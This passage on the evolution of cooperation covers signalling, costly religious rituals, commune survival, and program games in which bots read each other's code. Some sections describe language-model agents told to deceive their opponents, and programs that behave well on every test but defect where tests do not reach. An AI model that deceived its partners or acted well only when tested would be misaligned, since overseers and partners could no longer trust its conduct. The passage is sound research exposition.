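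He compared three simulations of 100 agents playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the first, cooperators recognised defectors, refused to help them and punished them. Cooperators made up nearly the whole population, and nearly everyone cooperated. The second added mimics, who defected if they could fool their partner and cooperated if the partner was likely to see through them. The median rate of cooperation over 100,000 generations was 82%, although agents inclined to defect usually outnumbered the cooperators. In the third, some mimics could also hide their defection afterwards and so escape punishment. These covert mimics took over almost completely, but the median rate of cooperation was still 60%.

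A high rate of cooperation is therefore weak evidence about how people would behave if they could cheat safely. This makes it hard to tell whether a marker is reliable. If members of a group have always helped one another where their neighbours could see them, their accent or dress may predict help only when neighbours are watching.

The models leave out reputation, memory and the choice of partners, which would make mimicry harder. Goodman thinks that hiding would have been difficult in small societies and became easier as groups grew. His modern example is affinity fraud, in which swindlers use signs of a shared identity to win people's trust and then take their money. Swindlers who belong to the group don't have to fake the marker.

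## Do costly religious displays keep free riders out?

A swindler who grows up in a community picks up its accent without effort. But many religious groups also make ongoing demands of their members, such as fasting, wearing distinctive clothes or giving up a day each week. These demands might protect cooperation by driving half-hearted members away, or by showing committed members whom they can trust.

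In *Sacrifice and Stigma* (1992), the economist Laurence Iannaccone treats religion as a club good, which members produce together and get more from when the others take part fully. Suppose half of a congregation gives eight hours a week, the other half gives two, and each member's benefit equals the average of 5. A ban on outside entertainment takes 1 unit of benefit from committed members, who seldom went out anyway, and 9 from half-hearted ones. The half-hearted members then do better to leave, because even a fully committed congregation would give them only 8, less than the 9 they lose. The committed members who stay get 8 − 1 = 7, up from 5, although the ban itself produces nothing. They may also give the group more time, because they have less to do elsewhere.

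Researchers tested this idea in a laboratory experiment that didn't involve religion (Oxford University Press, 2013). People could join groups in which the money they kept earned less. Members contributed more to the shared pot in groups that gave up more of these earnings. Sorting probably explains only part of this difference, because anyone has more reason to contribute when keeping the money earns less.

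The anthropologist William Irons proposed that rituals are "hard-to-fake" signs of commitment. A ritual that is equally burdensome for everyone can still be an honest signal if people who plan to stay gain more from being accepted than those who don't. In *Why aren't we all hutterites?* (2003), Richard Sosis suggested that members can bear the immediate burden because those who have performed the rituals since childhood feel it less than outsiders would. This kind of signalling works only if members notice who takes part and treat them better, whereas a ban can drive out the half-hearted even if nobody keeps track.

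### Which communes lasted

Communes are a good place to test both ideas because their members depend on shared work and any of them can shirk. Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, counted the demands that 83 nineteenth-century American communes made of their members, including prohibitions, such as those on alcohol, meat or sex, and requirements, such as handing over property. Religious communes that made more demands lasted longer, but in secular communes the number of demands made no clear difference.

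This is hard to explain by screening alone, since giving up meat should put off a half-hearted socialist as much as a half-hearted Christian. Sosis borrowed an explanation from the anthropologist Roy Rappaport, who argued that religious rituals sustain commitment better because nobody can disprove the beliefs behind them. The sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge argued similarly that members of a secular commune expect a better life now and may leave if they don't get it, while members of a religious one expect their main reward after death. *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) cites a study of 143 early American communes in which 63% of the religious ones survived for ten years, compared with 17% of the secular ones.

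The link between demands and survival doesn't prove that the demands kept communes going. A commune that lasts has more time to add rules and may leave fuller records of them. Other differences between communes could also matter, and Bader and colleagues tried to allow for these with modern data. They traced 454 communes from a 1995 directory and found that 86% of the religious ones still existed in 2000, compared with 78% of the others. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for features including size, age and land ownership. Joining fees and income sharing, which should both deter free riders, had no significant effect on survival either.

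These results are weaker evidence against the theory than they seem. Only 233 communes had complete data, so the estimates were imprecise. Communes that charged joining fees had about twice the odds of survival, and those that shared income had about half. Bader and colleagues left out another 96 communes that they couldn't trace, many of which had probably folded. Adjusting for age may also have hidden part of religion's effect, if religion helped some communes grow old. The directories didn't record rules about diet, dress or sex, which were among the demands Sosis and Bressler counted.

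### Do people who perform rituals cooperate more?

If rituals are honest signals, people who perform them should be better partners than people who don't. Sosis and the economist Bradley Ruffle tested this in kibbutzim, communal settlements in Israel. Two anonymous members of the same kibbutz each decided how much to take from an envelope containing 100 shekels. If the two amounts added up to more than 100, they got nothing. Otherwise, they kept what they took, and the experimenters increased the remainder by half and divided it equally between them. In religious kibbutzim, men took less the more often they attended communal prayer. Montserrat Soler later found a similar link between ritual and cooperation among followers of Candomblé, an Afro-Brazilian religion.

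Sacrifice may not be why people who take part in religious displays cooperate more. The review *Explaining costly religious practices* (Brusse, Handfield and Zollman, 2022) reports that in secular kibbutzim, members who ate together in the dining hall were also more cooperative, though eating together takes little sacrifice. People who spend more time together may care more about each other.

Observers tend to trust people who perform rituals. *Religiosity and gender bias structure social networks* (2024) cites research in two South Indian villages, where residents were more willing to form trusting relationships with regular worshippers and with people who performed costlier public rituals. In England, women who went to church more often received more help from fellow believers. In another study, people trusted those who gave to religious charities or kept dietary rules, even those of a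 different religion. Merely wearing a Christian symbol had no statistically significant effect on how much money others entrusted to the wearer.

There is less evidence that this trust is justified. Among the studies of observers' attitudes that Brusse and colleagues cite, only the kibbutz research also showed that people who performed the ritual were more cooperative. Even that correlation doesn't show that rituals sort cooperators from free riders, because the ritual itself might make people more cooperative. In Mauritius, researchers studied the Hindu ritual Thaipusam Kavadi, in which participants pierce their skin and carry heavy decorated altars in procession for hours. People who thought the ritual was more painful gave more to the temple afterwards, whether they had taken part or only watched. Sorting by willingness to suffer can't easily explain the generosity of the watchers, who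 hadn't suffered.

Group pressure could also explain who takes part. If a community shuns people who stay away from services, attendance may show only that someone doesn't want to be shunned. But enforcement can make a signal reliable. Brusse and colleagues give the example of a tattoo that marks its bearer as a member of a group. It does him little harm while he stays loyal, but it could get him killed if he tried to join a rival group, so someone who expects to switch sides would do better not to get one.

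### Displays that spread belief

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed in 2009 that costly acts persist because they persuade people who are learning what to believe. Someone who says blue mushrooms are safe is more convincing if they also eat them. Henrich called such acts credibility-enhancing displays.

In his model, people tend to copy common beliefs and practices, and those of successful people. They are also more likely to adopt a belief from someone who acts on it. Once they hold the belief, the practice seems less of a burden. For example, when churchgoers put money in a collection plate, onlookers may conclude that the givers really expect God to reward them. Some onlookers adopt the belief and start giving too, which persuades others.

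If the practice isn't too costly, the model has two stable outcomes. Either everyone has both the belief and the practice, or nobody has either. Once the number of people with both passes a tipping point, the belief and the practice spread to everyone, even if the practice leaves each person worse off.

There is good evidence that religious displays correlate with belief. *Cultural transmission and religious belief* (Ishii and Watanabe, 2024) reports that parents' enthusiastic religious behaviour predicts stronger belief in their children. A 2015 analysis of an international survey found that the number of other adults who behave this way also matters. Some of the evidence on parents relies on grown children's memories of how much their parents sacrificed, and believers may remember more sacrifice than non-believers do.

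Henrich's theory is compatible with signalling. Signalling explains how people identify believers but takes the number of believers as given, while Henrich's model explains how that number changes. Brusse and colleagues point out that persuasion alone doesn't explain why people who perform a ritual would cooperate more than people who don't. The belief itself must also encourage cooperation, as belief in a god who punishes cheats might. A population could then keep cooperating after everyone had adopted the ritual, even though the ritual no longer set anyone apart.

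### What believers expect in return

To show that a ritual deters free riders, researchers would need to know what people who don't perform it would gain or lose by doing so. Biologists have studied this kind of question in birds by attaching long feathers to males with short tails. Brusse and colleagues knew of no comparable research on people.

In *Estimated costs and benefits of participation in an extreme ritual in Mauritius*, Kundtová Klocová, Kundt and colleagues (2025) asked some participants to imagine taking part in the Kavadi ritual and others to imagine a strenuous hike. The 369 participants were Tamil Hindus, whose community performs Kavadi, and Christians, who rarely join in.

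Tamils expected less pain from the ritual than Christians did, as Sosis's theory predicts. About 77% of Tamils thought it would hurt only a little or not at all, compared with 41% of Christians. But Tamils also expected it to be more expensive, with about 76% putting the preparations at more than 4,000 rupees, compared with 54% of Christians. The answers about pain may also reflect good manners, because Tamils regard a show of pain as a sign of insincerity. Earlier studies in Spain and the United States found that Christians rated religious displays as more costly than secular people did, the opposite of what Sosis's theory predicts.

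The groups differed most clearly in the benefits they expected. Tamils listed more benefits and were more confident that the ritual would cure illness, solve money problems, purify them and drive away evil spirits. The groups didn't differ clearly in whether they thought taking part would make others trust them more. Kundtová Klocová and colleagues conclude that believers take part because they expect supernatural rewards as well as cooperation, while a free rider would consider only the benefits of cooperation.

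This could solve a problem with signalling in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where a defector gains b from being accepted and a cooperator gains only b − c. If a believer also expects a blessing worth v, a ritual that costs everyone k separates cooperative believers from unbelieving defectors when

b < k < b − c + v,

which is possible if v is greater than c. With b = 3, c = 1 and a blessing worth 2, a ritual that costs 3.5 is worthwhile for the believer, who expects 4 in return, but not for the unbeliever, who gains 3.

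However, this works only if believers are also willing to cooperate. A believer who cheats fellow worshippers still expects the blessing, so he expects 5 and has even more reason to take part than an honest believer. Christians in Mauritius are also an imperfect stand-in for free riders. Tamils who know the ritual well but care little about the community are more likely free riders, and the study didn't compare them with committed members. The theory suggests that believers accept greater costs in the hope of greater rewards, but the most common answer in both groups was that a more intense performance would bring no extra benefit.

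### When the display becomes cheap

Lang, Chvaja and colleagues (2022), in *Advertising cooperative phenotype through costly signals facilitates collective action*, measured how well a cost sorts people without a ritual that could change them or a belief to adopt. They first used a contribution game to classify 372 Czech students as cooperators, "tempted" cooperators or selfish players. The students then chose between two kinds of group for a five-round game with a shared pot. Everyone got 40 crowns per round, but members of one kind of group had to throw some of it away before each round as a sign of commitment. The required share was 15% for half the students and 2.5% for the rest.

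| | Chance of joining at 15% | Chance of joining at 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperators** | 57% | 67% |
| **Tempted cooperators** | 46% | 70% |
| **Selfish players** | 32% | 61% |

A quarter of all the students were selfish. If each type was equally common in both conditions, selfish players would be about 23% of those who chose the 2.5% sacrifice and 17% of those who chose the 15% sacrifice. The smaller sacrifice therefore hardly sorted people. The larger one seems to have sorted them better, but it also put off 43% of the cooperators. The estimates are too uncertain to firmly establish that difference in sorting.

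Students in groups that threw away 15% contributed a larger share of what they had left than students who had refused to throw that much away. They had a 6% chance of contributing nothing in a round, compared with 25% for those who had refused. But they earned no more, because the waste cancelled out the gains. Students who threw away only 2.5% earned the most, even though their groups had let in selfish players almost as readily as cooperators. One explanation is that cooperators contributed more because they expected others who had made the same choice to contribute more too.

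That success might not last. The students chose their groups before playing and couldn't switch afterwards, so free riders had no chance to learn which groups contributed more. In a real community, they could see which groups were generous and join one at a cost of one crown in forty. Members might respond by demanding a larger sacrifice, but this would put off more cooperators too.

A display can also persist after everyone has adopted it and it no longer keeps free riders out, as long as people still refuse to deal with anyone who doesn't perform it. Brusse and colleagues note that this situation is less stable than honest signalling, because people would do just as well if they ignored the display.

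## Can cooperation depend on the partner's whole policy instead of a marker?

A swindler can have the right accent or keep the right fast and still cheat, because neither requires helping anyone. Cooperators could avoid this by checking a partner's policy, the full rule for how the partner treats each person they might deal with. Suppose a cooperator helps a partner if and only if the partner's policy is to help that cooperator in return. A defector can pass this test only by adopting a policy that helps the person checking, so a perfect mimic would itself be a cooperator.

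A defector can pass a check that covers only part of its policy. *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, which announced a 2013 contest for programs that read each other's code, gave a sample entry that cooperates with any program that would cooperate with a particular unconditional cooperator. A program that cooperates with that unconditional cooperator and defects against everyone else passes this test. With b = 3 and c = 1, it earns 3 against the sample entry, which earns −1.

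Some rules depend only on the partner's behaviour, while others depend on features that don't affect behaviour, such as a label, a writing style or a secret handshake. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) draws this distinction for strategies written in ordinary language. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) gives an earlier definition that is easier to apply. Two policies are equivalent if they act the same way towards every possible partner, and a behaviour-based rule treats equivalent policies alike. Glass's formal version counts two policies as equivalent only if everyone else also treats them alike, which makes every rule in the group count as behaviour-based.

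### Judging partners by their past acts

People can seldom read each other's policies, but a person's past actions are a sample of their policy. In *Observations on Cooperation*, Heller and Mohlin (2018) modelled a large population in which players meet at random and each sees a few of the partner's past actions towards others. A small share of players follow fixed habits regardless of payoff. Mutual cooperation earns each player 1 and mutual defection earns 0. Defecting against a cooperator earns 1 + g, and cooperating with a defector loses l.

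Cooperation is stable if l is larger than g and players see at least two of their partner's past acts. Everyone except the habitual players then cooperates with partners who show no defections and defects against those who show two or more. When they see exactly one defection, some defect and others cooperate. If nobody reacted to a single defection, a player could defect occasionally and rarely be seen defecting twice. If everybody reacted, each defection would set off several more, and defection would spread through the population.

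One of their examples has g = 1, l = 3 and two visible acts, and its habitual players choose at random. A partner who shows one defection will defect again one time in six, so defecting against that partner gains ⅚ × 1 + ⅙ × 3 = 1.33 on average. But on average, two future partners will see the act. If a sixth of them respond by defecting, and each response lowers the player's payoff from 1 to −3, the expected loss is 2 × ⅙ × 4, which is also 1.33. Players who see one defection then do equally well by cooperating or defecting, and the mix is stable. Someone who always defects shows everyone two defections, and so gains nothing from ordinary players.

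If g is larger than l, defection is the only stable outcome under mild assumptions. Players then gain most by defecting against partners who are likely to cooperate, so they have the most reason to cheat those with good records. In the running example, g equals l because a defector saves c whatever the partner does. Players therefore have no reason of their own to treat partners with good and bad records differently. Cooperation is an equilibrium in this case, but only defection is evolutionarily stable.

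Heller and Mohlin also sketch what happens if players can use a secret handshake, but sending and checking it slightly lowers their payoff. When g is larger than l, the population keeps moving between defection and cooperation, as in Wiseman and Yilankaya's model. When l is larger, handshakers first replace the defectors. Players who judge partners by their past acts then replace the handshakers, because they don't lose payoff by checking the handshake. Eventually players stop sending it too, but they continue to cooperate.

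Every encounter in this model has the same stakes. Where stakes vary, someone could build a good record through small favours and then defect when there is more to gain, so a record is weaker evidence than the policy itself.

### Programs that match exactly

A computer program's code determines what it does, so sharing the code can reveal the program's whole policy. In a program game, each player submits a program, and each program reads the other's code before choosing to cooperate or defect. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term program equilibrium for a pair of programs where neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

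In the 1980s, R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard described the simplest cooperative example, a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two copies playing each other earn 2 each. The program defects against any other program, which then earns 0 by defecting or −1 by cooperating. No program can pass the test and then defect, because a program with the same code also cooperates.

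But this test depends on the program's text, not its behaviour. According to *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), the original program will defect against a copy that differs only by an added comment, a note that the computer ignores. Barasz and colleagues point out that a population of such programs would split into hostile cliques. The largest clique would do best, as the more common colour does in Crozier's paradox. A programmer could list other acceptable programs, but the list would cover only variants they had thought of.

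### Programs that look for a proof

Barasz and colleagues describe a more flexible program, FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its partner will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. A program that defects against FairBot earns 0, because no sound proof could show that it will cooperate. A program that cooperates with FairBot earns at most 2, so when two FairBots cooperate with each other, neither player can gain by switching to a different program.

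It is less obvious that two programs would cooperate when each must first prove that the other cooperates, because that depends on what the other can prove about it, and so on. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that they asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen. About 95% guessed that the search for a proof would fail and the programs would defect.

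Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. Suppose a formal system can prove that a statement is true if it has a proof. The theorem says that the system can then prove the statement. Here, the statement is that both FairBots cooperate. If it had a proof, each FairBot would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. This follows from their code alone, so the system can prove it. By Löb's theorem, the statement therefore has a proof, and both programs find it and cooperate.

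The theorem avoids an endless regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. Critch and colleagues state this sentence informally as "If this sentence is verified, then the agents will cooperate." If the programs verified the sentence, they could then verify cooperation and would cooperate, so the sentence is true. This argument itself verifies the sentence, so the programs do cooperate. A real program can search only for proofs up to some length, but the result still holds if the limit is high enough.

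The same reasoning can produce defection. Critch and colleagues consider a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its partner will defect. Two copies of it defect against each other if they can search far enough for a proof, even though the program seems more generous than FairBot. A proof of defection would make both defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. Cooperation therefore depends on what the programs do when they find no proof.

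FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, although it could earn 3 by defecting against them. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to defect against these programs. It cooperates only if it can prove that its partner will cooperate with it and would defect against an unconditional defector. FairBot and copies of PrudentBot meet both conditions, so PrudentBot cooperates with them.

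### Programs that run each other

A program could also find out what its partner will do by running the partner's code. But if both programs do this, each run starts another and neither program ever finishes. Caspar Oesterheld solved this in 2019 with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs its partner's program against itself and does whatever the partner does. When two copies meet, one of the nested runs eventually cooperates outright, and every run above it copies that choice, so both cooperate. With ε at 5%, this takes 20 runs on average.

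The small chance of unconditional cooperation gives defectors an opening. An unconditional defector receives help with probability ε, so it earns 3ε, or 0.15 if ε is 5%. A program that cooperates with probability p receives help with probability ε + (1 − ε)p and earns

3[ε + (1 − ε)p] − p = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)p.

This increases with p when ε is below two thirds, so full cooperation is the best response and earns 2. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives the same limit for a game with equivalent payoffs.

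In a mixed population, these programs always accept each other and accept plain defectors 5% of the time. They do better than defectors once they make up more than about 2.6% of the population, according to the formula for the accuracy cooperators need. FairBots never accept defectors, so they do better than defectors as soon as they have any chance of meeting each other.

The table shows what a player earns by running different programs against each kind of conditional cooperator. A rewritten copy behaves the same way as the original but has different code.

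| Partner's program | Exact copy earns | Rewritten copy earns | Unconditional defector earns | Unconditional cooperator earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exact match** | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 2 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| **Simulation, ε = 5%** | 2 | 2 | 0.15 | 2 |

Oesterheld also proved that programs using proofs cooperate with programs using simulation, although PrudentBot does so only if it tolerates partners that occasionally cooperate with defectors. The exact-match program defects against all of them, and they defect against it, except that the simulating program has a small chance of cooperating. Designers can therefore choose different methods and their programs can still cooperate, as long as each method tests behaviour.

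Simulation is harder with more players. In a group of three, each program has to run two others, so with ε at 5% every run starts 1.9 more on average, and the process may never end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which determines how many levels of simulation to run. Such programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. Without a shared list, simulation-based programs cannot sustain some of those outcomes.

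### How trust lets defectors back in

FairBot and the simulating program cooperate with unconditional cooperators as readily as with copies of themselves. When there are no defectors, everyone earns 2, so unconditional cooperators can become common by chance, as they can when everyone shares a tag. If reading a partner's policy takes time or effort, unconditional cooperators have an advantage because they don't do it, just as those in the cheap-talk models benefited from avoiding the effort of reasoning.

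If a share y of the population cooperates unconditionally and the rest are FairBots, a rare defector earns 3y, which is more than anyone else earns once y exceeds two thirds. In a population of 100, the descendants of one unconditional cooperator would reach 67 by luck alone about one time in 67. Defectors then spread, mainly by replacing unconditional cooperators. If any FairBots are left once the unconditional cooperators are gone, they can recover.

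PrudentBots counter this drift by defecting against unconditional cooperators. If a tenth of the population are PrudentBots and the rest cooperate with everyone they meet, an unconditional cooperator earns 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.7 on average, while a FairBot earns 2. But PrudentBots earn more than FairBots only by exploiting unconditional cooperators. When there are none, the two earn the same, and chance can remove the PrudentBots too. PrudentBots therefore work best against the drift if unconditional cooperators keep appearing in small numbers.

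### A tournament of written strategies

Glass compared the policy of punishing unconditional cooperators with that of protecting them. He wrote nine strategies in plain language and paired each with every strategy, including itself. In each pairing, one player could share 60 units equally or keep them all, and then the two swapped roles. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read both strategies and worked out each decision. Extra units were worth less to a player who already had many, so sharing lowered the giver's payoff by about 0.68 and raised the recipient's by 3.43.

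| Strategy | Shares with | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Mirror** | Those who would share with it | 59.06 |
| **Cooperation coalition** | Cooperators who are not too generous | 59.01 |
| **Chivalry** | Those who would share with an unconditional cooperator | 57.65 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | Those who reciprocate | 56.30 |
| **Anti-exploiter** | Those who seem cooperative or kind | 55.62 |
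| **Universalizability** | Those whose copies would share with each other | 55.62 |
| **Intelligence** | Those whose choices depend on the partner in a complex way | 52.86 |
| **Generous** | Everyone | 48.08 |
| **Selfish** | Nobody | 40.43 |

For each of the bottom six strategies, some other strategy did at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. That wasn't true of the top three, all of which share conditionally.

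Cooperation coalition and Chivalry both refuse to cooperate with defectors, but they treat unconditional cooperators differently. Cooperation coalition takes from unconditional cooperators because they support defectors. Chivalry takes from anyone who exploits unconditional cooperators, including Cooperation coalition, which takes from Chivalry in turn. Exploiting an unconditional cooperator gains a player 0.68, but each Chivalry player who retaliates withholds 3.43, so exploitation is worthwhile only if there are more than about five unconditional cooperators for each Chivalry player.

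Glass then modelled how the strategies' shares would change if players strongly favoured the more successful ones. In about 80% of runs from 2,000 random starting mixes, Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Conditional cooperator each ended up with a third of the population, and unconditional cooperators almost disappeared. In the other runs, Chivalry survived and unconditional cooperators made up about 17%. Nearly everyone shared in both outcomes. But this model always gives equal shares to strategies that earn the same, so it leaves out the drift that makes unconditional cooperators dangerous.

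Chivalry has the same weakness as the sample entry from the 2013 contest. A strategy that shares only with unconditional cooperators would pass Chivalry's test and then take everything from it. None of the nine strategies in the tournament did this, so the weakness didn't show up.

Mirror avoids this weakness because its rule depends on what the partner would do to Mirror itself, but this makes the rule circular. When two Mirrors meet, they follow their instructions whether they both share or both take. FairBots cooperate in this situation because of Löb's theorem, and programs that simulate their partner cooperate because each has a small chance of cooperating outright. The Mirrors shared because the language model acting as judge classified their strategy as cooperative in spirit. Two other language models made the same decision in at least 96% of cases, so the results didn't depend much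 on which model was the judge. This doesn't show that players would resolve the circularity the same way without a judge.

### Can anyone read the code?

Real programs are often hard to analyse. The 2013 contest had 21 entries, and Glass notes that the top three ignored their opponents' code and played at random. A similar contest in 2014 gave programs a built-in way to simulate each other safely.

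FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its partner will cooperate, so it defects against a cooperative program that it can't analyse. Critch and colleagues see some benefit in this, because it rewards programs for being easy to verify. They left open the question of when this would make a whole population easier to verify. But the simplest proof search takes time that grows exponentially with the proof's length, though better search methods could help. Cooper and colleagues add that it may be impossible to prove what a large neural network will do, whereas simulation only requires running it.

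Language models offer another way to read code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% when they replaced all meaningful names in the code. Models were less accurate on strategies that involved chance.

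If a reader were 88% accurate at judging both cooperators and defectors, cooperators would do better than defectors once they made up more than about 8% of the population. Newer models can probably read code more accurately. But the people who wrote these strategies weren't trying to fool a language model, and a program that cooperates with an unconditional cooperator may still defect against the program reading it.

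Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents run by the language model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. After each ten-round game, the agents could read the opponent's code and rewrite their own. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped. Only the agents told to deceive used feints with any frequency. They often tried to exploit their opponents but didn't earn much more than them.

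In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs gradually became simpler. They inspected the opponent's code most in the first game and later relied more on what the opponent had done. When the researchers used the average payoffs to model evolution, a population of only non-deceptive agents was stable, but so was a population of only deceptive agents. In a separate coin-collecting game on a grid, agents told only to maximise their payoff took over. The experiment therefore doesn't show that readable code is enough to keep deceptive agents out. It also can't show how much of the cooperation came from reading code, because players in a ten-round game can retaliate against defection without reading any.

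## What happens when the partner's policy is only partly visible?

An agent can rarely read its partner's whole policy. It may know only that the same company built both of them, or that they gave similar answers on a test. This partial information can still support cooperation, as long as a partner that switched to defecting would look different.

### One number for how different two policies are

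Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, studied a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma in which two players each submit a policy. Before acting, each policy receives only a single number, which measures roughly how different the two policies are. In the simplest example, a policy is defined by a threshold. It cooperates if the number is no higher than the threshold and defects otherwise. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each policy.

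If both players choose a threshold of 1, there is no gap, the noise never takes the number above 1, and both policies always cooperate. With b = 3 and c = 1, each player earns 2. Suppose one player lowers their threshold to 0.9, which opens a gap of 0.1. That player's policy now defects whenever its noise is above 0.8, or 20% of the time, which saves the player 0.2. But the gap also makes the other player's policy defect whenever its noise is above 0.9, or 10% of the time, and the first player loses 0.3. Cheating a little therefore lowers the first player's payoff from 2 to 1.9.

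The partner's cooperation falls half as fast as the player's own, so cooperation is stable if half of b is at least c. This condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with one half in place of relatedness. Other outcomes are also stable. Neither player gains by changing if both have thresholds of 0.5 and cooperate half the time, or if both have thresholds below zero and always defect.

The type of noise also matters. If the noise follows a bell curve and b is exactly 2c, both players choose the same threshold in equilibrium. That threshold can't be higher than the value at which the curve peaks, so the players cooperate at most half the time.

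Oesterheld and colleagues also proved that, with the right measure of difference, players who see only one number can sustain every outcome they could sustain with full access to each other's code. But the measure in their proof is 0 if both players submit the prescribed policies and 1 if either doesn't, which is close to the old test for identical code. The theorem therefore gives little evidence about what an ordinary measure of similarity would achieve.

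Ordinary similarity measures may lead to fairer outcomes. Suppose a measure treats both players alike, rates exact copies as most similar, and gives little information about policies that are far apart. In games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best equilibrium then gives both players the same payoff, because a player who was earning less could earn more by copying the other's policy.

### Can agents learn to cooperate this way?

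Oesterheld and colleagues trained neural networks on a harder version of the game, in which cooperating meant reproducing a particular mathematical function. Mutual cooperation was worth −1 to each network and mutual defection −5. In 26 runs, two networks started from random settings and took turns adapting to each other, and they generally ended up defecting. A network gains nothing by cooperating with similar partners until its partner does too, and the first secret handshaker faces the same problem.

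The results were much better when each network first trained separately to do well against copies of itself and against random networks. The pairs then reached partial cooperation in 26 of 28 runs. The average payoff across all 28 was −2.77, a little over halfway from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. The pairs had cooperated almost fully before they began adapting to each other, so they lost some of what they had learned.

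Oesterheld and colleagues warn that this training may also produce policies that cooperate with partners that aren't similar enough. A random network is easy to tell from a copy, and the preliminary training included no mimics.

### Is this just another green beard?

Oesterheld and colleagues argue that a similarity score differs from a tag. The score is calculated from the players' policies, so a player who changes policy risks changing the score. A tag has no necessary connection to policy, so a player can change policy and keep the tag. If two players each choose a tag and a policy for a single Prisoner's Dilemma, they defect in every equilibrium. Cooperation in tag models survives only because new tags keep replacing the ones that defectors have copied.

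They argue that a greenbeard gene gains from help between its carriers whenever b is greater than c, so it would make a carrier help another carrier who cannot help in return. In the similarity model, by contrast, a player in that position gives nothing, because the other player cannot reward the help.

That is a difference in who benefits. But their description of the greenbeard effect also assumes that individuals without the gene can't grow the beard, which rules out false beards. If a defector can get a good similarity score without changing its behavior, the score has the same weakness as any other marker.

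Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, proved a general version of this point. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the partner. Then, as long as the players don't choose their programs at random, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. One of their examples is a program that others can test but not read, which can behave well on every test and defect in any situation the tests left out.

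### How much information is enough?

Duclaux and colleagues then simulated what happens when programs can't disguise themselves, using eight programs and the payoffs of the running example. One program always cooperates and another always defects. Four others simulate how the partner would treat simple programs, such as an unconditional cooperator. The last two search for proofs, and one of them, DupocBot, is a FairBot with a limit on the length of its proofs.

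Under full transparency, each program correctly identifies the program it has met. All 1,000 simulated populations, which started from random mixes of the eight programs, ended in full cooperation under replicator dynamics. DupocBot survived in all of them, usually alongside unconditional cooperators and a program that does whatever its partner would do to an unconditional cooperator.

Full transparency can also help programs that target cooperators. When the researchers added two "troll" programs, the share of populations that reached full cooperation fell to 97.5%. One of the trolls identifies DupocBot by its exact code and defects against it, but cooperates with everyone else. The share returned to 100% after the researchers added two more proof-based programs, one of which treats the original eight programs just as DupocBot does but has different code.

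Under partial transparency, a program receives a probability for each of the eight programs its partner might be. Programs that resemble the real partner get higher probabilities. In the behavioural version, two programs resemble each other if they act the same way towards most of the eight. In the syntactic version, they resemble each other if a few edits would turn one program's code structure into the other's.

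The transparency level is the share of the uncertainty about the partner that such a signal removes. At a level of 0.48, about as much uncertainty remains as if the partner were equally likely to be any of three programs. Each program also has a caution level. At a caution level of 0.8, a program cooperates only if there is at least an 80% chance that its partner is one it would cooperate with.

The table shows the lowest transparency level at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

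| Caution level | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| **0.6** | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| **0.7** | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| **0.8** | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| **0.9** | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| **1** | 1 | 1 |

The change at these thresholds was abrupt. With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, every simulated population reached full cooperation, even though mutual defection was still an equilibrium. Below the thresholds, populations ended in defection except in three narrow ranges, where they cycled and cooperated about a fifth of the time.

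The jump is probably so sharp because all the programs in a simulation have the same caution level and follow an all-or-nothing rule. A population with mixed caution levels might change more gradually.

The programs also use less information than they have, because they only add up the probabilities in a partner's list. Even at low transparency, each partner produces a slightly different list, so a program that knew all eight lists could identify its partner exactly. The thresholds therefore depend on the simple adding rule as well as on how much the signal reveals.

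Sometimes one program can predict another only by proving that the other's search for a proof will fail. Nobody knows whether such a proof would fit within the same length limit, and the results above also assume that it wouldn't. If it would, 95.9% of populations reach full cooperation under full transparency, and there is no longer a single threshold under partial transparency. At higher caution levels, cooperation can appear at low transparency, disappear as transparency rises, and then return.

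The most important limitation is that the designer fixes the signal. The eight programs never mutate, so none can evolve to look like another. The thresholds show how much information cooperators need about partners that can't disguise themselves. Wherever DupocBot accepts its own copies, it would also accept a new program that defected but produced the same list as those copies.

### Telling language models how similar they are

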